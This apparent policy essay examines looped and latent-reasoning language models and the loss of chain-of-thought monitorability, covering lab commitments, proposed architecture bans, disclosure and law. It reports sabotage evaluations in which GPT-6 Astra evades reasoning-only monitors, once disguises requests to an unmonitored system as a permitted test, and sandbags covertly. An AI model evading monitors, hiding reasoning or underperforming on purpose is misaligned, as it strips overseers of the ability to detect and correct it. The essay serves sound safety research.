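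However, close scores on two tests, one of agent tasks and one of data analysis, do not make the models equal in general, and SenseTime trained Loop-9B with such tasks in mind. Under Schwethelm's formula, even with the more generous figure for two vectors, the loop makes Loop-9B about as good at predicting text as an ordinary model with 12 billion parameters. Its training would have to make up the rest of the difference from 27 billion. A comparison with an unlooped 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would show how much the loop contributed.

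### Inkling 2 Mini and the effect of extra passes

Inkling 2 Mini has had the most useful independent test of the three. Artificial Analysis scored it at 20 on its Intelligence Index, level with Qwen3.8-27B (*Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer*, 2026). Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen but used about 2.8 times less computation, by the firm's estimate. A task cost $0.59 and took 9 minutes with Inkling, compared with $3.53 and 38 minutes with Qwen.

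Most of this saving comes from Inkling's mixture of experts, not from its loop. Qwen uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token. Inkling would use 3.4 billion if it ran each layer once, but the loop's extra passes raise this to 5.4 billion. The test can't show whether the loop improves the answers enough to justify the extra computation.

The same page shows that GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored 28 at $0.15 per task. This comparison is more relevant to competitive pressure, because it means OpenAI already sold a better model than Inkling for a quarter of the price. Inkling appeals to people because they can run it on a laptop and adapt it, but that gives a frontier laboratory no reason to change the design of its best models.

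Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) also reports experiments that outsiders could not run on Astra. The company trained a research version with a variable loop count and released it alongside the main model. Its no-CoT time horizon was 16 seconds with one pass and 37 seconds with three. The written reasoning became shorter with more passes but remained legible. Extra passes also helped on tests with long documents, but not on tests of factual knowledge, which seems to depend mainly on the number of parameters.

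If the research version repeats half of its 24 layers, as Inkling 2 Mini does, going from one pass to three doubles the number of layers computed. The horizon grew 2.3 times with that change. The earlier comparison of open-weight models implied that doubling the layers would increase the horizon about sixfold, so repeated layers seem to add much less hidden reasoning than new ones, as that estimate's author expected. At the rate in this experiment, GLM-5.4's loop would lengthen its horizon by roughly 45%.

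A less reassuring result is that the research version kept improving on a test of serial reasoning up to ten passes, twice as many as in its training. This bears on Greenblatt's question about whether OpenAI could run Astra at a much greater depth. At least one model can benefit from passes well beyond the number it was trained with, although its developers had prepared it for a variable number. GLM-5.4 always makes two passes and may not work well with four.

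Thinking Machines Lab found no upward trend in sabotage tests as it added loops. This is limited evidence, because a model that can do only 37 seconds of human work without writing out its reasoning has little ability to form a hidden plan. The same tests would be more informative on a model close to Astra, whose estimated horizon is around 30 minutes.

### Investment in looped models

Investors have taken an interest in looping, but the sums clearly meant for it are small. *智谱下场，投资人抢投Loop架构* (2026), an article from the venture-capital news site 投中网, reports that Z.ai recently raised about $5 billion. About 60% of that will go to the next GLM base models, what the company calls fully self-directed training, and computing infrastructure. None of these purposes is specific to looping, although the article reports that the market sees this as an all-out bet on loops.

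The same article counts Thinking Machines Lab's reported $2 billion seed round as an investment in looped models, but investors put up that money well before the company had released one. A better example is FaceMind, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2023 that has made looped architectures its main business. It has raised "tens of millions" of yuan (between $1.5 million and $15 million) from backers including the security company Qihoo 360.

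投中网 also exaggerates the technology's progress. It credits the flagship with gains that Z.ai measured on the 30-billion-parameter model, and says Astra no longer produces reasoning tokens, although Astra does write out its reasoning. Investors who rely on such accounts may overestimate how much looping has achieved, and could press laboratories to adopt it even where it offers no technical advantage.

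Z.ai seems to want larger models as well as loops. It intends to increase both model size and loop depth, according to 新智元's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026), a promotional article about FaceMind. Brokers' notes summarised in 中财网's *智谱GLM-5.4 Loop架构突破 参数不增性能跃升* (2026) say that Z.ai plans a flagship with about 3 trillion parameters for December. If the notes are right, the company is about to spend heavily on the kind of model that GLM-5.4 supposedly matches. Maier reports that Z.ai also wants to vary the number of passes, giving harder tokens more.

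### Did Astra influence the Chinese developers?

Chinese developers knew about looping before the report about Astra came out in September 2026. FaceMind published a paper on looped models in June, and Nanbeige and Loopie followed in July. After the Astra report, Raschka used Nanbeige's published design to illustrate what OpenAI might have done.

GLM-5.4 and Loop-9B came afterwards, so some influence is possible. The 12 weeks between the report and Z.ai's announcement would be very little time to train a 750-billion-parameter model from scratch, but might be enough to convert an existing one. But Z.ai says it tested the loop at 1, 4, 30 and 750 billion parameters, and that work may well have begun before September. SenseTime had even less time to start Loop-9B in response to Astra, because it released a preview before the final version.

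Neither company appears to have credited Astra. Z.ai says it chose looping because long software projects, mechanical design and extended reasoning need more computation per token, not more stored knowledge. SenseTime presents Loop-9B as continuing its preview's work on getting more from a given number of parameters. The link between Astra and GLM-5.4 comes mainly from the Chinese press, which describes two leading companies betting on the same idea.

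Z.ai and SenseTime most likely got the idea from research that was already public, and the news about Astra probably made it easier to justify putting a loop into a major product. Any demonstration effect from Astra ran from a frontier laboratory to smaller developers, and there is no sign yet of one in the other direction. OpenAI had reportedly adopted looping before either model appeared, and its study of how architecture affects monitoring, by Pachocki and colleagues, came out on 10 November, a week before Loop-9B.

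### Few public responses

As of 5 December, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear not to have responded publicly to GLM-5.4. Less than two weeks had passed, and Z.ai had published no flagship scores and released no weights for them to test. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of either restraint or indifference, and they may be running private experiments.

Safety researchers also seem to have paid much less attention to GLM-5.4 than to Astra, which had alarmed several of them within hours. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, posted on 5 December, draganover (2026) argues that models which predict text better can also do more without written reasoning, and mentions Astra as an example of an architecture that could add to the problem. The muted reaction to GLM-5.4 makes sense if researchers worry mainly about the most capable models, or if Astra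 has already made two passes seem normal. In the second case, Astra's precedent would have done harm even if Astra itself is safe.

Z.ai and SenseTime do not appear to have published any tests of monitorability. Z.ai treats the shorter chain of thought in its experiment as an efficiency gain, and it has not explained what its "safety hardening" involves. The phrase could refer to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, which would not make its reasoning easier to monitor. Of the three companies, only Thinking Machines Lab, with a much smaller model, is known to have measured how its loop affects written reasoning.

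### What would convince a frontier laboratory

A well-informed laboratory would need much better evidence than Z.ai has published before it changed its plans because of GLM-5.4. The most useful tests would be these:

- Z.ai could continue training two copies of the same base model, one with the loop and one without, until both have used equal computation. The unlooped copy would see more data. This would show whether the loop is better than simply training for longer.
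- Z.ai says it has tried the loop at four sizes, so it could publish all four results. A benefit that grows from 1 to 750 billion parameters would interest a laboratory far more than one good result at 30 billion.
- Both copies would need the same extensive reinforcement learning before the comparison. A gain from 19% to 30% in competition maths might disappear once the ordinary model has learned to reason well in text.
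- Accuracy should be set against the total cost of an answer, including every token of "marathon thinking". A better score per token is of little use to customers if the model writes four times as many tokens.
- Independent testers would need the flagship's weights, along with an unlooped model that had the same training. Switching off the second pass in GLM-5.4 would not be a fair substitute, because the later layers have learned to expect its output.
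- The two copies should also take tests of monitorability. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses 43 benchmarks that are cheap to run, and tests of hidden sabotage could follow.

A frontier laboratory could run most of these tests on its own models without waiting for Z.ai. The announcement describes the gates and the cache in enough detail to copy the general approach, and an experiment at 30 billion parameters is small for such a laboratory. GLM-5.4's main influence may therefore be to prompt private experiments. The laboratory would find its own results more persuasive than Z.ai's claim about 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

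## Commitments and proposals to limit opaque reasoning

If a frontier laboratory tried Z.ai's gated loop on its own models and got good results, few formal rules would stop it from going further. No law forbids latent reasoning, and no frontier laboratory appears to have publicly promised to avoid it. The laboratories' restraint depends on recommendations, statements of intent and the views of their employees. Since OpenAI released Astra, researchers have argued over whether to ban certain architectures, require a minimum level of monitorability, or have developers disclose how much their models can do without text.

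### What the laboratories have promised

Korbak and colleagues wrote the 2025 monitorability paper as individuals, although the press has called it a joint statement by rival laboratories. They recommend that frontier developers "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability". A laboratory could follow this recommendation and still adopt latent reasoning.

The companies came closer to a shared position on 27 January 2026, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum asks developers to publish evaluations of monitorability and use the results to guide their choices of algorithms, data and architecture. It also asks them, "all else equal", not to train reasoning to "look nice", and to "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning". The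 architecture preference applies only until interpretability methods, which are used to work out what a model's internal numbers mean, can provide similar insight.

This is a weak constraint. The Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. Its example of a sensible choice is rejecting a change that would "slightly increase the capability of the model" while making the reasoning much less legible. It doesn't discuss a change that brings a large gain. If a small developer demonstrated one, all else would no longer be equal, so the norm would weaken as laboratories became more tempted to break it.

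OpenAI has said more in its own name. In his essay, Pachocki writes that the company has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" and will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra calls preserving monitorability "a core goal of the research program". The rule against supervising reasoning is the most specific of these statements, but it concerns training, so a laboratory could follow it with any architecture.

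OpenAI also said that it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its alignment training carries over to new situations, The Stack reported. The company does not appear to have said where the limit is or how it would measure it. By contrast, its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, sets formal levels for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches one. Without a similar level for monitorability, outsiders can't tell how close GPT-6 Astra already is to the limit.

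Apart from the Forum's norms, neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable statement about architecture. But Anthropic's safety case seems to depend on readable reasoning. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a LessWrong post, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that the main argument in current reports on alignment risk is that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage without an auditor or monitor catching them. Hubinger thinks this argument depends heavily on the chain of thought. A laboratory that gave up readable reasoning would need a new argument that its models were safe to use.

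A laboratory can also weaken readable reasoning by accident. Anthropic acknowledged in a risk report that it had unintentionally put training pressure on its models' chain of thought. Google DeepMind has contributed mainly technical work, including its researchers' proposal of a measure called opaque serial depth. The company could use this measure to define a limit on opaque reasoning, but it does not appear to have set one.

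Some employees want stronger commitments than their companies have made. After the news about Astra, Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, wrote that the day a frontier laboratory trained a recurrent model at full scale "would be one of the darkest in the current AI era". He did not think Astra was such a model, and he hoped the laboratories would jointly commit to never training one. His colleague Micah Carroll called for shared bounds on monitorability in a post that, like Korbak's, does not commit OpenAI to anything.

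There is some reason to take the companies' intentions seriously. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which their models misbehaved. No law required this delay. But the companies were responding to visible failures of their own, and a competitor's success would put a different kind of pressure on them.

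### Is readable reasoning worth protecting?

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the whole approach in the days after the Astra story. He argued that the chain of thought was always going to be too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety. He thought the effort to protect it had been worthwhile, but didn't want its legibility to become a principle. He considered strategies that depend on that principle "definitely doomed" because the technique will eventually stop working.

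Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation answered that this is no reason to break a useful tool early, when nobody has a long-term replacement. Achiam replied that he was making a stronger claim, that coordinating everyone around something so brittle was itself about as bad a strategy as he could imagine. Shavit disagreed that the technique was an unsound basis for coordination and pointed to research, much of it from OpenAI, on measuring how far it can be trusted.

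Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the chain of thought "our best current tool for safety & interpretability" and said that losing it would be a major tragedy. His field would have to supply a replacement. He wasn't too worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he was concerned about a slippery slope towards a large number of loops.

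The two sides also disagree about how quickly interpretability will improve. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon, stressing that this was a personal view, predicted that interpretability-based monitors would be at least competitive with chain-of-thought monitors within a year. Greenblatt doubted that strong methods would arrive so soon. He thought interpretability-based monitors might overtake chain-of-thought monitors by then, but only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value for monitoring, which would not be reassuring.

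Pachocki's essay supports both sides. He calls chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how alignment training generalises, which supports Shavit's point that nothing is ready to replace it. He also writes that the company's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing", as Achiam would expect. A safeguard that lasts only a few years can still be worth protecting if developers have no other during those years. Achiam's argument is stronger against a permanent rule, or against spending so much effort on the chain of thought that work on alternatives suffers. The Forum's wording partly meets this objection, since the Forum prefers written reasoning only until something equally good exists.

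### Banning certain architectures

The simplest proposal is for laboratories to promise not to train models that reason extensively without text. A laboratory can check a design against this rule before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how dangerous the finished model would be.

The rule needs a definition, and a participant in Hubinger's thread suggests banning models whose serial depth can grow without limit as they work, arguing that this has a precise mathematical meaning. The ban would cover Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer. It would not cover GLM-5.4 or, as far as anyone knows, Astra. But it would cover U-MoLT even if a developer adopted it only to reduce serving costs, while allowing a looped model with 500 passes per token. Irving's objection that a limit on depth must be very low applies here too. A useful ban would therefore also need a maximum depth, and researchers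 don't agree on one.

Any such limit would also forbid some designs that might be fairly readable. When Zou, Qi and colleagues replaced their hybrid agent's vectors with ordinary words, its score on a maths test fell by only one point. This doesn't prove that such designs are safe, but a ban would stop frontier laboratories from testing whether the result holds for their own models.

A ban would also not address the problems that arise in ordinary transformers. If OpenAI is right about Astra, most of the recent decline in monitorability has little to do with architecture. *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026) points out that agents can develop their own shared meanings for ordinary words, so they may stop being understandable while they still write English.

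### Requiring a measured level of monitorability

Hubinger prefers a rule about results, under which laboratories would use a model internally only if it fails to carry out covert sabotage in a test. As in SHADE-Arena, the model has an ordinary task and a difficult hidden one, and a monitor of similar ability watches it. The monitor can use whatever interpretability techniques the laboratory uses in practice. Testers do their best to bring out the model's abilities, perhaps by training it on the sabotage tasks, to find out whether it could fool the monitor if it tried. Hubinger thinks that current models would still fail at the sabotage. He would begin with something weaker than a full ban, such as a joint statement.

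The test is attractive because people who disagree about latent reasoning could all accept it. A laboratory could let its models reason in vectors if interpretability researchers learn to read them well enough. If a model gets past the monitor, the laboratory can improve the monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to watch. The test also covers a model that has become so capable that it no longer needs to write much down. Microsoft took a similar position on 8 December 2026. According to Baronchelli, the company argued that developers should give advanced agents more autonomy in research only if people can monitor them. Scribner (2026) reported in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned the same day about agents communicating in a language of their own.

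The most detailed reply in Hubinger's thread argues for a ban on architectures, ideally combined with his test, because a laboratory would get its test results only after it had trained the model and had every incentive to use it. Hubinger calls the choice of how hard to push the model the trickiest question. That leaves plenty of room for argument, and the reply predicts that the arguments would always lean towards deployment. Going back to the old architecture would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run, so a laboratory would be more likely to try a little fine-tuning and declare the problem fixed.

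The same reply points out that sabotage tests cover only behaviours that researchers already know to look for. Written reasoning can also reveal a problem nobody had thought of, and a laboratory could lose that benefit without failing any test.

Another comment defends the test on the grounds that a new design is easier to remove from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitoring. But that evidence might come too late, because a new architecture might make little difference at first but speed up later progress in reasoning without text. Suppose that ordinary models and a new design both start with a no-CoT time horizon of 30 minutes, which doubles every 12 months for ordinary models and every 8 months for the new design. After a year, the horizons are 60 and 85 minutes, and the laboratory could easily attribute the difference to noise or better training. After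 two years, they are two hours and four hours. By then the laboratory may have built its software, chips and research around the new design.

OpenAI's tests of Astra give an idea of how such a rule might work. In one, testers asked the model to complete a real coding task while secretly doing something like disabling monitoring or copying protected weights. According to OpenAI, Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at getting past monitors that saw only its reasoning, but it almost never got past a specialised monitor that also saw its actions. In one exception, it sent requests to an unmonitored system and presented this as a permitted test.

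Astra might therefore come close to satisfying Hubinger's rule, even though its written reasoning had become a much worse guide to what it was doing. Hubinger could reasonably say that the rule should work this way, because what matters is whether the laboratory catches the sabotage. But OpenAI only prompted Astra to evade the monitors, and a model trained to evade them would probably do better.

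Training also matters because a model might fail the sabotage tests on purpose to look safe. OpenAI told both models to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor reading Sol's reasoning caught nearly every case, while one reading Astra's caught fewer than 11%. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model underperformed covertly.

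A required level of monitorability also has to be measured. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed the metric and many of the tests that OpenAI uses, so a laboratory could in principle set a minimum score. But Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She thinks talk of auditing companies' safety claims is premature, and wants companies to share their evidence first.

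### Disclosing opaque serial depth

Redwood Research proposed a version of this on 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release. It wants companies to report the opaque serial depth of their near-frontier models, including prototypes that only their staff use. Pachocki had just compared the depth of OpenAI's models with GPT-4's, but without giving a method or letting anyone check. Under Redwood's proposal, a company would publish its method, apply the same method to open-weight models and report its own models' depth as a multiple of theirs. Outsiders could then interpret a figure such as "three times as deep as GLM-5", and the company wouldn't have to reveal its model's design.

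An outside organisation would verify the figures. It wouldn't have to see the architecture, because Redwood thinks that interviews with employees might be enough if the employees could also report false claims to it directly. Companies would also publish three kinds of information about their plans:

- which architectures they think could allow much more latent reasoning, and how they would recognise one
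- what evidence would persuade them that such a design is still monitorable
- how they intend to trade performance against monitorability

Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research computing and staff the laboratories devote to these architectures. Outsiders might then notice a change of direction before it produced a finished model.

Depth alone is weak evidence of what a model does, so Redwood also wants companies to share the results of monitorability tests about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increases depth. Outside experts would see the full results and run their own tests. In the simplest test, testers tell a model to sabotage a task without the monitor noticing. In harder versions, they improve the prompt or train the model to evade the monitor. Companies could also track whether a new design improves what a model can do without written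 reasoning faster than it improves the model's overall abilities.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much monitors benefit from seeing the reasoning. Much of this reporting looks feasible. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company reported all four indicators, but each indicator had been reported by at least one of them.

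Access to the reasoning itself is harder to arrange. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable, and secondarily because it feared copying. For similar reasons, the Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publishing reasoning. Outside testers therefore depend on the company for access to it. When AISI tested Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

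Measuring depth can also miss important changes. It wouldn't show that Astra had become better at controlling what it writes. Redwood acknowledges that agents could pass each other parts of their KV caches with only a small increase in depth, which could be a serious form of hidden communication.

Achiam raised a different objection in his reaction to the Astra story. He argued that revealing frontier models' technical methods speeds up the spread of their capabilities, and that only an extraordinary public interest should justify it. Even a bare ratio could have this effect. If OpenAI disclosed that its best model was ten times as deep as the last one, every competitor would learn that many loops can work at the frontier. This would cause the kind of demonstration effect that supporters of disclosure want to prevent. Redwood accepts that companies would reveal some intellectual property,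 but thinks the public interest justifies it. That seems right while depths are low, because low figures would reassure competitors that nobody is racing ahead, but it is less clear what would happen after the first high figure.

Disclosure also doesn't prevent anything. A company could report a large increase in depth, explain its reasons and carry on.

### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to a binding duty. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the kind of reporting proposed in the 2025 monitorability paper to be filed with the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. Under the July 2025 version, companies that sign the code's safety chapter submit a report on each model that poses "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models. The report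 must describe changes that affect the risks, including new architectures that substantially improve capability or efficiency. It must also include information that bears on how well safety measures work, and the code gives the example of a chain of thought that is less legible to people.

The example fits this subject unusually well, but the code only requires reporting. It sets no minimum level of legibility and doesn't ban any architecture. The reports go to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary. It is also arguable whether the wording covers a model like Astra, whose reasoning had become shorter and easier for the model to control but was still mostly understandable.

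OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that hasn't signed must still evaluate any model with systemic risk that it offers in Europe and reduce serious risks, but it can show that it complies in another way. The Act itself doesn't mention the chain of thought.

The United States relies on voluntary agreements. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Auditors could in principle look at monitorability, but there is no sign that the accord requires them to.

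An earlier voluntary framework, from August, concerns cybersecurity. The government asks frontier laboratories to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor, but keeps the details private, which makes the rules hard for developers outside the talks to follow. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy.

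Pachocki wants governments to go further, with "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. If rivals had to meet the same standard, companies would have less reason to fear that their restraint would only help a competitor.

### When the strong result comes from a developer that has not signed

Suppose that a developer like Z.ai, outside all the voluntary agreements, publishes a much stronger result than GLM-5.4's and releases the weights. The measures would apply to it very differently:

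| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers a review | What happens to the open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on architectures | Laboratories that agree to it | A plan to train a forbidden design | Nothing |
| Required monitorability | Laboratories that agree to it | Internal use of a new model | Outsiders can test them but not recall them |
| Disclosure of depth | Companies that agree to it, for near-frontier models | A regular report, or a large rise in depth | Outsiders can calculate their depth |
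| EU AI Act | Anyone offering a systemic-risk model in the EU | Training computation, or a decision by the regulator | The Act applies to them too |

The voluntary measures would not apply to the developer, but they would affect laboratories that wanted to copy it. Under a ban, a signatory could not train a similar model. It would have to accept the performance gap or withdraw from the agreement, which would at least be public. Under Hubinger's rule, it could train the model but not use it internally until the model had passed the test. Under Redwood's proposal, it could train the model and use it internally, but would have to include it in its next report once the model was near the frontier. Only a ban that applied to models of every size would cover small experiments. This gap matters because a laboratory would probably test an outside idea on a small model first.

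None of the three proposals would be triggered by another developer's result. A laboratory could agree in advance to publish its own assessment whenever an outside latent-reasoning model outperformed models that reason in writing in a compute-matched comparison, and to say whether it planned to adopt latent reasoning too. This would take little effort and give other laboratories a chance to respond together before any of them had started a large training run.

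Disclosure works best for models with open weights. Once Z.ai releases GLM-5.4, anyone with the skills can calculate its depth and test what it does without written reasoning, whatever the company reports. Redwood's method depends on open-weight models because it uses them as the basis for comparison. Outsiders could run the same tests on a stronger open-weight successor, and they would know more about its design than about Astra's.

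But they could not undo the release. If a model fails, Hubinger proposes improving the monitor or going back to the earlier design. Both remedies assume that one organisation controls how people use the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without a monitor, or train it further to hide its reasoning.

The EU's rules reach furthest beyond the signatories, but they might miss the most relevant case. As adopted, the AI Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. A common estimate multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of tokens and then by six. For the base model that GLM-5.4 builds on, this gives

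6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴,

about two-thirds of the threshold. Later training, including the loop, may have taken GLM-5.4 over it, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below. Loop-9B is much further away. At 14.6 billion parameters per token, SenseTime would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The better a small developer's method is, the less computation it needs for a given result, and the more likely its model is to stay under a limit based on computation.

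## How an outside result changes a laboratory's decision

Existing rules would rarely stop a frontier laboratory from copying a strong outside result, so its choice depends mostly on whether it expects to gain from doing so. The result can affect that judgement in four ways. It can make the laboratory more confident that the method works at scale. It can make the method easier to copy, if the developer publishes the recipe. It can lead the laboratory to expect its rivals to adopt the method. It can also make giving up readable reasoning easier to justify to employees, customers and regulators.

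### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose that a working method of latent reasoning would be worth 10 to a laboratory, that losing the ability to monitor its model would cost it 4, and that developing the method would cost 3. The laboratory pays for development even if the method fails, but it gains the benefit and loses the monitoring only if the method works. The expected value of going ahead is

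chance of success × (benefit − lost monitoring − penalty) − development cost,

where the penalty is anything else that deploying the model would cost, such as a fine or a damaged reputation.

| Situation | Chance of success | Penalty | Development cost | Expected value | Benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside result | 20% | 0 | 3 | −1.8 | 19.0 |
| An outsider shows that the method works | 70% | 0 | 3 | +1.2 | 8.3 |
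| Deployment now carries a penalty | 70% | 3 | 3 | −0.9 | 11.3 |
| The outsider also publishes the recipe | 70% | 3 | 1 | +1.1 | 8.4 |

The demonstration makes adoption worthwhile. Adding the penalty makes it no longer worthwhile, and adding the recipe makes it worthwhile again. A laboratory that faced both the penalty and the full development cost would only break even, even if it were certain of success.

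A recipe can also change a laboratory's decision without changing its estimate of the chance of success. If that chance stays at 20% and there is no penalty, cutting the development cost to 1 raises the expected value from −1.8 to +0.2. A laboratory that still thinks the method will probably fail would then have a reason to try it.

A laboratory can test a method before committing to it. Suppose a small experiment costs 0.3 and reliably shows whether the method works. The laboratory would then spend the remaining 3, for a return of 6, only after a success. With a 20% chance of success, the plan is worth 0.2 × (6 − 3) − 0.3 = +0.3. No small experiment is that reliable, but the calculation shows why a laboratory might investigate a method it does not yet intend to adopt. It also shows why an outsider's result matters less to a laboratory that has already done the experiment, as OpenAI had before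 DeepSeek-R1.

How much monitoring is lost depends on the design. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran ByteDance's Ouro models with four, six and eight passes. In some tests they gave the model the correct answer as if it were the user's guess, told it to hide what had influenced it, and checked whether its reasoning still revealed its reliance on the guess. When they went from four passes to eight, the smaller model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. Scores changed little on five of the eight tasks. They also found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

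A laboratory might therefore lose much less than 4 from a few loops. If it loses 1, the benefit it needs after the outsider's demonstration falls from 8.3 to 5.3. It could then reach a very opaque design through a series of small changes, each of which looked worthwhile at the time.

### Expecting rivals to adopt

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) describes a coordination problem in which all developers might benefit from keeping to monitorable designs, but each might abandon them for fear of being outcompeted.

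Suppose two laboratories both know the method works and can copy it for 1, and that 7 of the benefit comes from winning the other's customers and 3 from lower costs. A laboratory that adopts the method alone gains 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, while the other loses 7. If both adopt it, neither wins customers, and each ends up with 3 − 4 − 1 = −2. Each laboratory does better by adopting the method, whether or not the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that both could verify would solve it.

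An agreement is much harder to reach if most of the benefit comes from lower costs. If 3 comes from customers and 7 from lower costs, each laboratory ends up with 7 − 4 − 1 = +2 when both adopt. They would then have no commercial reason to restrain each other, and only their own concern about safety or outside pressure would stop them from adopting.

Neither version includes the risk to anyone else. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, an essay from September 2026, describes readable reasoning as both a private and a public good, and argues that laboratories will therefore give up too much of it by default. If losing monitoring did 12 units of harm to the world and only 4 of them fell on the laboratory, the laboratory would consider only those 4 in its decision.

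The mere belief that a rival has moved to latent reasoning is enough to start a race. The same essay quotes OpenAI's Micah Carroll, who wrote that a race to the bottom caused by a false belief about OpenAI's models would be "incredibly stupid". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* presents disclosure as a partial solution, because each developer may hesitate to make sacrifices for monitorability without assurance that its competitors are doing the same. Disclosure would also make a loss of monitorability more embarrassing. But embarrassment alone may not be enough of a penalty, since OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability, drew criticism that included questions from Senator Chris Van Hollen, and released the model anyway.

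An outside result could reduce that penalty further. The first laboratory to adopt extensive latent reasoning would face most of the criticism, while later ones could say they were only keeping up. Other considerations can outweigh several of the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations, so a laboratory that pointed to a large, publicly reported gain could adopt latent reasoning without clearly breaking them. Companies already use competition to explain why they can't slow down alone. In 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published the text of a statement on the pace of AI development, which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it.

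### The monitorability tax

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) includes one of the few measurements of a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and tested each at many levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

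Suppose a company sells the larger model at low effort. The smaller model can match its ability, but only by using more compute on each answer. With that extra compute, the larger model could have thought for longer and given slightly better answers. The monitorability tax is therefore the extra compute if the company would otherwise have kept the larger model at low effort, or the slightly lower performance if it would otherwise have let that model think for longer. OpenAI found that accepting a small loss of capability greatly improved monitorability.

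The measurements are preliminary, because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend. OpenAI also left out how long users would wait, which could matter a great deal to a company selling a coding assistant. More importantly, every model in the study wrote out its reasoning, so the results show what a laboratory gives up by choosing a smaller model that writes more but not how much it gives up by avoiding latent reasoning.

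OpenAI also found a way to improve monitoring without changing the model. After the model answered, the researchers asked a follow-up question, such as whether it had used a hint, and gave the monitor the resulting reasoning. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. A company could ask follow-up questions only about suspicious answers, which would take less compute than having the model reason longer every time. However, the reasoning about the follow-up question revealed more than the answers to it did, so the method would be much less useful if that reasoning became unreadable too.

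Nobody knows how large a gain from latent reasoning would lead laboratories to abandon voluntary restraint. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, a post that accompanied the paper by Delaney and colleagues, suggests that laboratories will probably adopt latent reasoning if it is more than about three times as efficient. In an informal survey of technically minded people in AI safety, the median guess was a tenfold gain by the time of artificial general intelligence, though answers varied enormously. If the post and the median guess are both right, voluntary restraint will eventually fail.

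Most gains measured so far are less than threefold. Training in the *SMELT* experiments was 1.1 to 1.2 times as efficient, and the hybrid agents of Zou, Qi and colleagues ran at most 2.6 times as fast as text-only ones. LOTUS had a larger speed-up, but only on short problems that it solved one at a time. No published experiment has shown a threefold reduction in the total cost of running a frontier model at equal quality.

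The threshold could also be lower than a threefold gain. Many businesses were complaining about the cost of the most advanced models when Astra came out, according to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026). A laboratory losing customers over price might give up some monitorability for a 1.5-fold gain, especially if it thought its other monitors were good enough.

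### Private reasons to keep reasoning readable

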